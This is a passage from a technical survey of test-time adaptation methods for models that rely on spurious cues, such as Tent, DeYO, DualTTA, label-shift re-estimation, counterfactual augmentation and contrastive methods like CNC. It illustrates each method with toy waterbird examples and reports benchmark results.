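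Extra steps do less harm in energy-based adaptation. When Xiao and colleagues adapted paintings on PACS, accuracy rose for about 80 steps and then fell slightly. They suspected that the decline came from the class summary, which the network infers from a single unlabelled picture. When they replaced this summary with one computed from the true class, accuracy rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off.

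## What tells the system which features mislead

In the toy example, a waterbird on land has the feature vector (1, −1). The first number is evidence for "waterbird" and the second for "landbird", but nothing marks the second as misleading. A person can tell that it is because they know the task is to name the bird, but a system with only the picture and a model that relies on the background lacks that information.

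### Two worlds with the same pictures

Suppose every waterbird in a training set appears over water, with label 1, and every landbird appears over land, with label −1. The labels could refer to the bird (world A) or to the background (world B), in which case the bird is the spurious cue. Every training picture has the same label in both worlds, so training produces the same model. At test time all four combinations of bird and background appear equally often in both worlds, so the unlabelled test pictures are the same too. The worlds differ only in the correct labels for some test pictures, such as a waterbird on land, which belongs to class 1 in world A and class −1 in world B.

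A test-time method receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it gives the same answers, apart from any randomness. On the mismatched pictures, every answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. A method that gets 90% of them right in world A therefore gets 10% right in world B, and every method averages 50% over the two worlds. More test pictures or more revision steps can't change that average. A method that does well in world A must rely on an assumption that is false in world B.

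The real Waterbirds training set contains evidence against world B. Of its 4,795 pictures, 240 show a bird on a mismatched background, and these are labeled by the bird. But a test-time method usually has access only to the trained model, which may have learned little from those 240. For example, a method that relies on the toy head will treat the background as the better guide to the label.

Knowing which feature is core is not enough for a system to use the other one well. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) gives a small counterexample. Let the core feature S and the other feature U be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one world, the label is 1 when S = 1 and U = 1, and 0 otherwise. In another, it is 1 when S = 1 and U = 0, and 0 otherwise. In both worlds, the label is 1 half of the time when S = 1 and never when S = 0, and the unlabelled inputs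 have the same distribution. A system with only this information cannot tell whether U = 0 or U = 1 rules out the label 1.

The knowledge of which features mislead has to come from outside the test pictures. TACT gets it from the designer's choice of alterations. Other methods get it from the model's confidence, the shape of objects, labels for the cue, several training environments or a named shortcut, and each of these sources can be wrong.

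### Why confidence misleads

Entropy minimisation assumes that confident answers tend to be right, so that making the model more confident will make it more accurate. With two classes and a linear head, a short calculation shows what the update does. The entropy H depends on the feature vector z only through the score s = w·z, where w holds the head's weights, and its gradient is

∇H(z) = −s p(1 − p) w,

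where p is the probability that the model gives to "waterbird". To lower H, a step adds a multiple of w when the score is positive and subtracts one when it is negative. The waterbird on land has a score of −0.5, so the step subtracts. Taking away 0.1 times the weights gives

(1, −1) − 0.1 × (1, 1.5) = (0.9, −1.15),

with a score of 0.9 − 1.725 = −0.825. The probability of "waterbird" falls from 38% to 30%, and the entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.61. The step has done its job, and the model is now more confidently wrong. It has weakened the bird number and strengthened the background number, which moved further because the head gives it more weight.

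Methods such as Tent change the model's weights instead, so an error on one input can spread to others. Applied to the toy head, the same kind of step moves w along the current picture's feature vector. One waterbird on land can change the weights from (1, 1.5) to (0.9, 1.6). If a landbird on water comes next, it scores 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the model is more confident in that error too. Tent itself adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, but a wrong prediction can reinforce itself there in a similar way.

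EATA and SAR, two successors of Tent, try to avoid this by learning only from low-entropy inputs. That filter works badly when the cue is strong. The bird in front of a dense forest, (1, −3), has an entropy of only 0.13 and would pass easily. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same pattern on real pictures. They sorted the pictures in the worst-performing Waterbirds group by entropy, and the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy.

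They also derived a condition for when learning from an input does damage. They call an input harmful if lowering its entropy shrinks the gap between the average scores of the two classes. For a linear classifier, this happens when

ŷ v(x) · (μ₊ − μ₋) < 0.

Here v(x) is the input's vector of underlying factors, ŷ is the predicted class (1 or −1), and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the test inputs that truly belong to each class. In a toy test set with four equal groups, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0). For the waterbird on land, which the model classifies as a landbird, the left side is −2, so the picture is harmful. The model's confidence does not affect the sign.

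Learning from a correct prediction can still be harmful. Suppose that 90% of test waterbirds are over land and 90% of landbirds are over water, so the difference between the averages is (2, −1.6). A waterbird on the open sea with the vector (1, 2) gets a confident, correct score of 4, but the left side of the condition is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2. Most of the score came from the background, and learning from this picture would strengthen a cue that is now misleading for most birds. A running system can't apply the test directly, because μ₊ and μ₋ depend on the true labels.

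### Destroying the object's shape

Lee and colleagues' remedy, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), replaces the missing labels with an assumption about vision: the shape of an object is a core feature. For each test picture x, DeYO cuts the image into a grid of patches, shuffles them to get x′, and runs both versions through the model. It then measures how much the shuffling lowers the probability of the class that the model first predicted:

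drop = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′).

A large drop suggests that the prediction depended on shape, while a small or negative drop suggests that it depended on something that survives shuffling, such as the colour and texture of a forest. DeYO learns only from pictures with both low entropy and a large drop. It lowers the entropy of its predictions on these pictures, giving more weight to those with lower entropy and larger drops.

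If shuffling sets the bird number in the toy vector to zero, the probability of "waterbird" for the waterbird on water falls from 92% to 82%, a drop of 0.11. For the waterbird on land, the probability of "landbird" rises from 62% to 82%, which counts as a drop of −0.20, because the bird was evidence against the predicted class. The bird in front of the dense forest has a drop of −0.02. A threshold of zero would keep the correct prediction and reject both errors, including the confident one. But Lee and colleagues got their best results on corrupted images with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3, which would leave the toy model with none of the three images to learn from. The method needs a model that already relies on shape for a fair number of its predictions.

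Under the spurious shift in Waterbirds, DeYO raised worst-group accuracy from 64.90% to 73.92% and average accuracy from 83.16% to 87.42%. All five rival methods that Lee and colleagues tested lowered worst-group accuracy, and Tent reduced it to 54.14%. They also tested the methods on ColoredMNIST, where the task is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the spurious cue is the digit's colour, red or green. DeYO raised worst-group accuracy there from 20.05% to 67.39%, while no other method exceeded the 50% expected from random guessing.

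DeYO's final Waterbirds score is about the same as Le et al. and Kirichenko et al. got from ordinary training without adaptation. DeYO clearly improves the model it starts from, but it still scores far below retraining the head with balanced labels.

A further experiment supports the claim that shape, rather than confidence, is the useful signal under spurious shift. On Waterbirds, selecting pictures by the drop alone worked better than selecting by both the drop and entropy. On ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark, using both filters worked best. Even there, under heavy Gaussian noise, the unadapted model correctly classified only 49.1% of the pictures that passed both filters, which made up 9.9% of the total. Among confident pictures that failed the shape test, it classified 33.5% correctly.

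The assumption about shape can fail in two ways. A chest drain has a distinctive shape, so shuffling an X-ray breaks up the tube as well as the lung, and a prediction based entirely on the tube could show a large drop and pass. In other tasks, perhaps with tissue slides, the core feature may be a fine texture that survives inside each patch, and DeYO would then discard good predictions.

### Learning from probable errors

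DeYO does not use the pictures it rejects. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DualTTA, which uses some of them as examples of what the model should unlearn. DualTTA also adds a second alteration that should leave the object recognisable. It randomly shifts the average and spread of each channel in an early layer's output. These two statistics carry much of a picture's colour, contrast and texture.

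DualTTA compares the probability of the predicted class before and after each alteration:

- If shuffling lowers it by more than 0.4 and restyling lowers it by less than 0.7, the prediction counts as likely correct, and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
- If shuffling lowers it by less than 0.4 and restyling lowers it by more than 0.7, the prediction counts as likely incorrect, and DualTTA raises its entropy.

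The update uses no other pictures. The 0.7 threshold is lenient because a prediction can lose more than half its probability under restyling and still count as stable.

The toy head shows why raising entropy might help. Lowering entropy on the waterbird on water adds a multiple of (1, 1) to the weights, and raising it on the waterbird on land adds a multiple of (1, −1). With steps of 0.1, the changes to the background weight cancel, and the weights go from (1, 1.5) to (1.2, 1.5). The waterbird on land now scores −0.3 instead of −0.5. However, the updates from raising entropy shrink as the score approaches zero, where entropy is at its maximum. With small steps, this bird's score would therefore end up near zero, and the toy model still wouldn't classify it correctly.

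Nguyen Phuong and colleagues reran DeYO and its rivals, so their worst-group figures also provide a check on the earlier ones (all in per cent):

| Method | Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues | Waterbirds, Nguyen Phuong and colleagues | ColoredMNIST, Lee and colleagues | ColoredMNIST, Nguyen Phuong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.90 | 62.90 | 20.05 | 20.14 |
| Tent | 54.14 | 54.99 | 9.80 | 8.99 |
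| EATA | 52.38 | 52.18 | 17.98 | 17.59 |
| SAR | 53.41 | 53.59 | 12.36 | 11.82 |
| DeYO | 73.92 | 71.98 | 67.39 | 65.59 |
| DualTTA | – | 72.53 | – | 68.82 |

The two sets of results agree closely. In both, three entropy-based methods hurt the worst group, and DeYO helps it. DualTTA beats DeYO on Waterbirds by only about half a point, and DualTTA's score is below the one Lee and colleagues reported for DeYO. The improvement is clearer on ColoredMNIST, where average accuracy also rose from 77.98% to 82.12%.

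On ColoredMNIST, that average fell to 74.63% when DualTTA ran without the shuffling test and to 79.17% without the restyling test. When DualTTA kept both tests but skipped unlearning, the step that raises entropy on likely errors, the average was 80.65%, which preserves most of its gain over DeYO on this dataset.

On ImageNet-C pictures with impulse noise, 82% of the predictions DualTTA sorted as "likely incorrect" were wrong, but so were 29% of those it sorted as "likely correct". DualTTA makes the model more confident in those errors too. Other methods sometimes do better on corrupted images. With a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation, DualTTA averaged 41.83% on ImageNet-C, compared with 45.38% for EATA.

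### Re-estimating the correlation

A background can remain useful when its correlation with the label changes. If most test waterbirds appear over land, a land background becomes evidence for a waterbird, and a system that learns this can do better than one that ignores backgrounds. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) designed test-time label-shift adaptation for such cases in *Beyond Invariance*.

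Let y be the label and a the value of the cue. The method assumes that p(x | y, a) stays the same between training and test. Waterbirds on land must look the same in both datasets, though they may become more or less common. During training, Sun and colleagues use labels for the cue as well as the class, and train the model to predict both together. For Waterbirds it outputs four probabilities, one for each group. By Bayes' rule, these can be adjusted for new group frequencies:

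p_test(y, a | x) ∝ p_train(y, a | x) · p_test(y, a) / p_train(y, a).

Suppose a waterbird on land is ten times as likely as a landbird on land to produce a particular blurry picture with a clear land background. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 3,498 landbirds on land, so under the training frequencies the probability that the picture shows a waterbird is 560 / (560 + 3,498), or 14%. If all four groups are equally common at test time, the probability for the same picture is 10/11, or 91%.

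The system has to estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled pictures. It does so with expectation-maximisation, or EM, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and updating the frequencies that those guesses imply:

1. Start with the group frequencies in the training data.
2. Use the formula above to compute each test picture's probability of belonging to each group.
3. Average these probabilities over all test pictures to get new frequencies, and return to step 2 until they settle.

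If every picture were unambiguous, this would amount to counting the pictures in each group. When some are ambiguous, the likelihood that EM maximises still has a single maximum under weak conditions, so the group frequencies are identifiable. The two-world problem doesn't arise because the training labels already establish which feature is the bird and which is the background.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on ColoredMNIST and on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. In the X-ray task, the label was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. They trained on data with a strong correlation between label and cue, then created 21 test distributions ranging from perfect correlation in one direction to perfect correlation in the other. The ordinary model got steadily worse as the test data moved away from the training data, while models that ignored the cue performed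 about equally well throughout. The adapted model matched those models when label and cue were unrelated and beat them when the correlation was strong in either direction. It worked with batches of 64 test images, and with batches of 512 it came closer to the performance possible with the true frequencies.

On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 95.23% with the method and 93.19% with ordinary training. Sun and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of 88.38%, but they measured it before any test-time adjustment, on a model trained to act as if all groups were equally common. It is therefore not evidence that re-estimating frequencies helps the worst group, and in some cases re-estimating should hurt that group. If 95% of test waterbirds really are over water, the adjustment will favour that pairing when a picture is ambiguous, which should raise average accuracy but lower accuracy on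 waterbirds over land.

The method also did worse than ordinary training on CivilComments, with 85.03% average accuracy against 88.00%. The largest group made up 55% of the training data and 65% of the test data. The ordinary model had learned features suited to that group, and Sun and colleagues suggest that re-estimating frequencies could not make up for this advantage.

The method's main assumption is that p(x | y, a) stays the same, which would not hold with a new kind of camera or an unlabelled second cue. It also needs cue labels during training, although a preliminary experiment gave good worst-group results with up to 90% of those labels missing. Some uses may be unacceptable even when they improve accuracy. For example, a hospital may not want a diagnosis to depend on a patient's sex.

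### Letting stable features label unstable ones

Eastwood and colleagues use training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, instead of labels for the cue. They look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and call these stable and the rest unstable. At test time the stable features provide pseudo-labels, guesses that stand in for true labels, and the system uses them to relearn how the unstable features relate to the label.

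This seems circular, because a weak teacher should produce a weak student. Eastwood and colleagues prove that it can work anyway. Let S be the stable feature, U the unstable one and Y the label. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Y has two possible values, 0 and 1. (An extension covers more classes.)
- Once Y is known, S and U are independent of each other.
- S carries at least some information about Y in the test environment.

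If these conditions hold, the relation between S and Y and a set of unlabelled pairs of S and U together determine the full relation among all three. Since S is stable, the system can learn its relation to Y during training, and the test inputs provide the pairs of S and U.

The calculation starts by drawing a pseudo-label Ŷ for each input at random, with the probability that S gives. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s for which the pseudo-label is right. The system can estimate both without labels if the stable predictor is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 75% probability are right 75% of the time. Next, the system trains a classifier to predict Ŷ from U, and corrects its output for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

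Pr(Y = 1 | U) = (Pr(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

One of the paper's synthetic tests shows how this plays out. The stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature agrees 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% of the time at test. Because the pseudo-labels are random draws from a 75% predictor, they are right just 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Among test inputs with U = 1, the true label is 1 in 10% of cases, but the pseudo-label is 1 in 40%. The correction recovers the truth:

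(0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.10.

Finally, the system combines the two sources by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. If S gives a 75% probability of label 1 and U gives 10%, the result is 25% when both labels are equally common. U now outweighs S, even though S's predictions were used to train it. It should, because reversing a feature that is wrong 90% of the time makes it 90% accurate.

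In this experiment, a model trained the ordinary way classified 9.9% of test inputs correctly. Retraining it on its own pseudo-labels left its accuracy at 9.9%, because it had relied on the misleading feature to produce those labels. The stable part of Eastwood and colleagues' model reached 74.7%, and the whole model reached 89.2% after adaptation, just short of the maximum of 90%.

In a second synthetic test, S directly influenced U, which breaks the independence condition, but accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been mild in the test environment, or that some weaker condition is enough. On the PACS images, where the domains differ in style, adaptation added between 2.1 and 2.9 points in each of the four test domains. It gave no clear advantage on the Camelyon17 tumour slides, where all methods performed similarly once properly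 tuned.

The independence condition matters in general. In the coin-toss example, S and U are dependent once the label is known, so the correction formula gives a 25% probability of label 1 for either value of U, although the true probabilities are 0% and 50%. Something similar could happen with bird pictures if reeds hide birds on water but not birds on land, because the background would then affect how well the system can see the bird.

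Eastwood and colleagues regard finding a stable and calibrated predictor as perhaps the greatest challenge in practice. The theorem also guarantees success only with enough unlabelled data. When S is barely informative, ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors in the estimates.

### Editing the cue

If a user can name the cue, the system can change it and see what happens. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, apply this idea to text. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a biography and decides whether its subject is an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is gender. An editor, which can be another language model, writes one version of the biography for each gender and keeps everything else the same. The classifier scores every version, and the method averages the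 results:

f(x) = Σₐ wₐ(x) M(xₐ),

where xₐ is the text with the shortcut set to a, M is the model's predicted probability of the label and the weights wₐ add up to 1. Every biography yields the same set of edited versions whichever gender it started with, so with fixed weights the original gender can't affect the answer.

The same averaging also fixes the toy classifier. For the waterbird on land, the version with water scores 2.5 and the version with land scores −0.5. These scores correspond to waterbird probabilities of 92% and 38%, which average 65%, so the model now answers "waterbird". The waterbird on water has the same two scores and so gets the same answer. The two landbirds each average 35% and are also classified correctly.

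Equal weights rank the inputs correctly but usually give the wrong probabilities. If the toy head's weight on the bird is accurate, the bird alone justifies a probability of 73%, not 65%. The best weights depend on how often each value of the shortcut appeared with similar content in the training data. Matton and colleagues point out that, in general, the trained model and unlabelled test data don't determine those weights. They propose estimating the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This assumes that these probabilities match the training data and that the edits differ only in the shortcut.

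Matton and colleagues tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Besides the biography task, the models judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data with a strong correlation between shortcut and label, then reversed the correlation at test time. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

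| Fine-tuning and task | No edits | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, maths | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Whole text, occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Label only, maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.791 |
| Label only, occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 |

Both kinds of averaging removed most of the damage. The estimated weights did better when fine-tuning covered the whole text, because the model then learned the probabilities of texts and labels from the same data. They did worse when it covered only the label, especially on the occupation task. There, the model's text probabilities still reflect its earlier training, where gender and occupation may be correlated differently.

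Matton and colleagues therefore added a procedure, Select-CTTA, that chooses between the two weightings without labels. It checks how strongly the edits change the predictions, whether the estimated weights nearly always favour one value of the shortcut, and whether text and label probabilities reflect the same correlation. If any check fails, it uses equal weights. It picked the better option in most cases. With models that had not been fine-tuned, it always chose equal weights, and AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on the maths task but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations.

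None of these checks can detect that a user has named the wrong feature. If someone edits the bird in the toy pictures instead of the background, a waterbird on land yields scores of −0.5 and −2.5, with an average probability of 23%. The method then classifies every picture by its scenery, which is wrong for every mismatched picture in world A and right for every one in world B. The check on the strength of the shortcut would not catch the mistake, because swapping the bird changes the log-odds by 2, four times the threshold of 0.5 that Matton and colleagues used.

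## Contrastive objectives in training and at test time

A contrastive objective pulls the feature vectors of some pairs of examples together and pushes those of other pairs apart. The choice of pairs determines which differences between pictures the network should discard.

### The loss for three pictures

The standard contrastive loss is called InfoNCE. It takes an anchor x, a positive x⁺ whose features should resemble the anchor's, and m negatives x₁⁻, …, xₘ⁻ whose features should not. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, write the loss for one anchor as

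L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ].

The encoder f computes a feature vector and scales it to length 1, so each dot product is a similarity between −1 and 1. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and a small τ puts most of the weight on the negatives most similar to the anchor. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 100%.

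Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water, (1, 1). The positive is another crop of the same photograph with the same features, and the only negative is a landbird on water, (−1, 1). Their scaled similarities to the anchor are 1 and 0. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the positive's share of the sum is 7.39/8.39 = 88% and the loss is 0.13.

Training would lower that loss by changing the encoder. If the encoder dropped the background number, the negative's similarity would fall to −1 and the loss to 0.02. If it dropped the bird number instead, all three vectors would be identical and the loss would rise to 0.69. Other triples give different results:

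| Anchor and positive | Negative | Keep both features | Drop background | Drop bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops of a waterbird on water | Landbird on land | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two crops of a waterbird on water | Landbird on water | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird on water, waterbird on land | Landbird on water | 0.69 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

In the top row, an encoder that uses only the background does as well as one that uses only the bird. This row is the typical case when the positive is a second crop of the anchor image and the negatives are random training images, because 73% of the Waterbirds training set is landbirds on land and only 4% is landbirds on water. Cropping can't remove the background from the features if both crops contain it. In the bottom row, the positive has the same label as the anchor but a different background, and the negative has a different label but the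 same background. An encoder that relies on the background therefore places the negative close to the anchor and the positive far from it.

### Why a lower loss can come with a shortcut

Robinson and colleagues prove a general version of the top row. They define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its output distribution is the same for every value of that feature. They show that, with independent, uniformly distributed features and unlimited negatives, some encoders minimise InfoNCE while suppressing a given feature, and others minimise it while distinguishing all the feature's values. Minimising the loss perfectly therefore doesn't determine which features the encoder keeps.

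In one experiment, 33 encoders were trained with different settings on images that each had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. A linear classifier was then fitted to each encoder's features for each property. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss had fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, a lower loss likewise went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects behind them.

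Harder comparisons, made with a low temperature or with negatives chosen for their similarity to the anchor, led the encoders to learn shape and texture better and colour worse. Robinson and colleagues explain this by showing that if the anchor, positive and negatives all share the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. In the middle row of the table, for example, all three pictures contain water.

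Their remedy, implicit feature modification, moves the positive's feature vector away from the anchor and the negatives' vectors towards it. This weakens the features the encoder was using to distinguish the positive from the negatives. The encoder then trains on the average of the original and modified losses. The method reduced feature suppression without the same trade-off between features. These experiments concern which features an encoder learns, and none of them changes the correlation between cue and label from training to test.

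### Choosing pairs during training

Building the triples in the bottom row seems to require knowing each picture's background. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, get around this by using a first model's predictions as a stand-in for the cue. Their method, CNC, has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early or penalise large weights so that it doesn't memorise the labels. Record its prediction for every training picture. (Grouping its feature vectors into clusters, one per class, worked better than using its output directly.)
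2. For each anchor, choose positives with the same label but a different prediction, and negatives with a different label but the same prediction.
3. Train a second model to minimise λL_con + (1 − λ)L_class, where L_con is a version of InfoNCE with several positives, L_class is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the balance.

The toy head predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water. For a waterbird on water, the positives are therefore waterbirds on land, which the head classifies as landbirds, and the negatives are landbirds on water, which it classifies as waterbirds. With two classes, each positive or negative pair contains exactly one picture that the first model misclassifies, so a first model that had memorised every label would provide no pairs.

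Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for aligning features within a class. Let L_align(y) be the average distance between the feature vectors of two groups with label y, taking the largest value if there are more than two groups. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_worst(y) − L_avg(y) ≤ B C₁ L_align(y) + max_g C₂ √(8 log(G/δ)/n_g).

The left side is the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss for label y. B limits the size of the head's weights, C₁ limits how quickly the loss can change with the head's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. G is the number of groups with label y, and n_g is the number of training images in group g.

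In the toy example, the two waterbird groups are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), a distance of 2. Dropping the background reduces both the distance and the first term of the bound to zero, but the second term remains. With 56 waterbirds on land and δ = 0.05, the second term equals 0.73C₂. Since no gap can exceed C₂, the bound guarantees very little for the group that most needs improvement. An encoder could also get perfect alignment by giving every picture the same feature vector. The gap would be zero but the model would be useless, which is why CNC keeps the classification loss.

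The experimental evidence is stronger. CNC reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 89.9% and 88.9%. CNC lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 90.9%. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy of 68.9% was about the same as that of JTT, a simpler method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors.

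Zhang and colleagues then varied how they chose the pairs on Waterbirds:

| Choice of pairs | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by label only | 62.3% | 0.693 | 0.484 |
| CNC positives, negatives by label only | 82.2% | 0.622 | 0.160 |
| CNC positives, negatives by prediction only | 86.1% | 0.667 | 0.016 |
| Full CNC | 88.5% | 0.602 | 0.002 |

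(The last column is an estimate of the mutual information between the features and the background, which is zero if the features say nothing about it.)

A contrastive loss with pairs chosen by label alone did no better than ordinary training, so nearly all of CNC's gain comes from how it chooses pairs. Choosing negatives by prediction gave a higher alignment loss than choosing them by label but also a higher worst-group accuracy, which fits the theory less well. Accuracy followed the amount of background information in the features more closely than it followed the distance in the bound.

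CNC's main weakness is its reliance on the first model's predictions to identify the spurious attribute. On coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues replaced these predictions with the true colours and then randomised some of them. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with no noise to 61.3% with 10% noise and 53.2% with 25%. JTT's accuracy fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%. On Waterbirds, the first model's predictions matched the background 94.7% of the time, but a model that had learned a subtler cue less thoroughly would produce worse contrastive pairs.

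Image generators now allow a more direct approach. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use one model to find the bird in each training picture, another to outline it and a third to paint four new backgrounds around it. Each positive pair shows the same bird against two different backgrounds. After contrastive training, they fine-tune the network with group DRO.

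Their method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Without the contrastive stage, group DRO trained on the same generated pictures reached 89.6%, so the pairs added about three points beyond the effect of the extra pictures. Leaving out the short period of group-balanced training before group DRO lowered accuracy more, by about 4.8 points. The best competing method in Yadav and colleagues' comparison scored 92.4%, well within the variation between runs, and head retraining scored 92.3%. On MetaShift, another set of photographs with misleading contexts, the lead was larger, at 81.7% against 78.3%. Unlike CNC, the method uses group labels in training, and it relies on a detector that needs the target object specified in advance.

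### Using the loss again on test inputs

All of the methods above run entirely before deployment, but a contrastive loss can also serve as the auxiliary loss in test-time training. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (not the group behind TACT) used one this way in *TTT++* (2021). Their auxiliary task is to match two altered views of the same picture, with the other pictures in the batch as negatives.

Updating the encoder on this task at test time can damage the features that the classifier needs. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with two interlocking crescents of points and a simpler auxiliary task. After a large shift, the auxiliary updates moved the decision boundary further from the right place. To prevent this, TTT++ stores the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training features and adds a penalty at test time:

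‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²,

where μ′ and Σ′ come from recent test inputs. It applies the same penalty to the output of the contrastive head. In the crescent example, the full method raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

The main tests covered corrupted images, newly collected photographs and a change from computer-generated to real pictures. The figures are error rates in per cent, so lower is better:

| Test data | No adaptation | Penalty only | Contrastive loss only | Both |
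|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 29.1 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C (corrupted) | 61.2 | 35.8 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 12.1 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| VisDA-C (generated to real) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 25.7 | 22.5 |

The contrastive loss accounts for almost all of the improvement on the new photographs. Some of its benefit may come from training with it rather than from the test-time updates. The original test-time training paper examined this possibility by also evaluating a jointly trained model without updating it.

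There are reasons to doubt that these gains would carry over to spurious shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if the features end up containing nothing about the class beyond the auxiliary label s, the accuracy is

Σ_s P(s) Σ_y P(y | s)².

An auxiliary label that matches the class 95% of the time would give an accuracy of 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. But the proof assumes that the relationship between the class and the auxiliary label is the same at test time as in training. If the network mostly learned to recognise scenery from the auxiliary task, the balanced Waterbirds test set would break that assumption, and both the agreement between label and class and the accuracy would drop to 50%.

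The penalty has the same weakness as energy-based adaptation because it makes test features resemble training features. In the toy version of Waterbirds, the bird and background numbers have a correlation of 0.87 in the training set and zero in the balanced test set. Matching the training covariance would push the encoder to restore that correlation.

*NC-TTT* (Osowiechi, Vargas Hakim et al., 2024) contrasts features with different amounts of noise rather than different images. During training, it adds either a little or a lot of noise to compressed features and trains a small discriminator to tell the two apart. At test time, it updates the encoder so that the discriminator scores the test features as close to the training data, then restores the original weights after each batch.

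Accuracy rose from 53.82% to 82.43% on CIFAR-10-C and from 46.31% to 62.71% on VisDA-C. Accuracy usually peaked after about 20 updates, and more updates reduced it for some kinds of noise. In the same comparison, TTT++ scored 81.46% on CIFAR-10-C, whereas its own paper implies 90.2%. The two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking, because their unadapted models also differ by 17 points. Under spurious shift, a test for unfamiliar features may not detect a waterbird on land, because the combination is rare in the training data but its parts are familiar.

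Both methods require control over the original training. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaContrast, which starts from any trained classifier. For each test picture, AdaContrast finds the most similar feature vectors in a memory of recent test pictures and averages their predicted probabilities to get a pseudo-label. It then applies InfoNCE to two heavily altered views of the picture, leaving out any negatives with the same pseudo-label. It also trains the classifier on the pseudo-labels and discourages it from assigning all the pictures to a few classes.

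AdaContrast reached 86.8% average accuracy on VisDA-C, 3.8 points above the previous best, and 67.8% on seven changes of style between photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. Chen and colleagues argue that the neighbours' votes can correct individual mistakes. That is plausible when errors are scattered, but under spurious shift they are clustered. The nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land may well be other waterbirds on land, and the toy head classifies all of them as landbirds.

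The choice of negatives makes things worse. CNC uses negatives with the same prediction as the anchor, whereas AdaContrast uses negatives with a different one. When predictions follow the background, AdaContrast's negatives for a waterbird on land all have water backgrounds, and they include both waterbirds and landbirds. With one negative of each kind, two identical views of the anchor and τ = 0.5, an encoder that keeps both features has a loss of 0.14. Dropping the background feature raises the loss to 0.70, while dropping the bird feature lowers it to 0.04. The contrastive term would therefore favour an encoder that relies on the background.

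### Revising features with fixed weights

A system can also keep all its weights fixed and use a contrastive signal to adjust the features of the current input. The clearest recent example comes from language models that reason by repeatedly updating an internal vector, called a latent state, instead of writing out each step as text. *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (Malarkkan, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to each update, using a method called Trajectory-Invariant Latent Refinement (TILR).

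It uses two reference models, a better one and a worse one, which are usually a late and an early version of the same model. If f is the model's update function and h_{t−1} the previous state, TILR first blends the old state with the new one:

h̃ₜ = αh_{t−1} + (1 − α)f(h_{t−1}).

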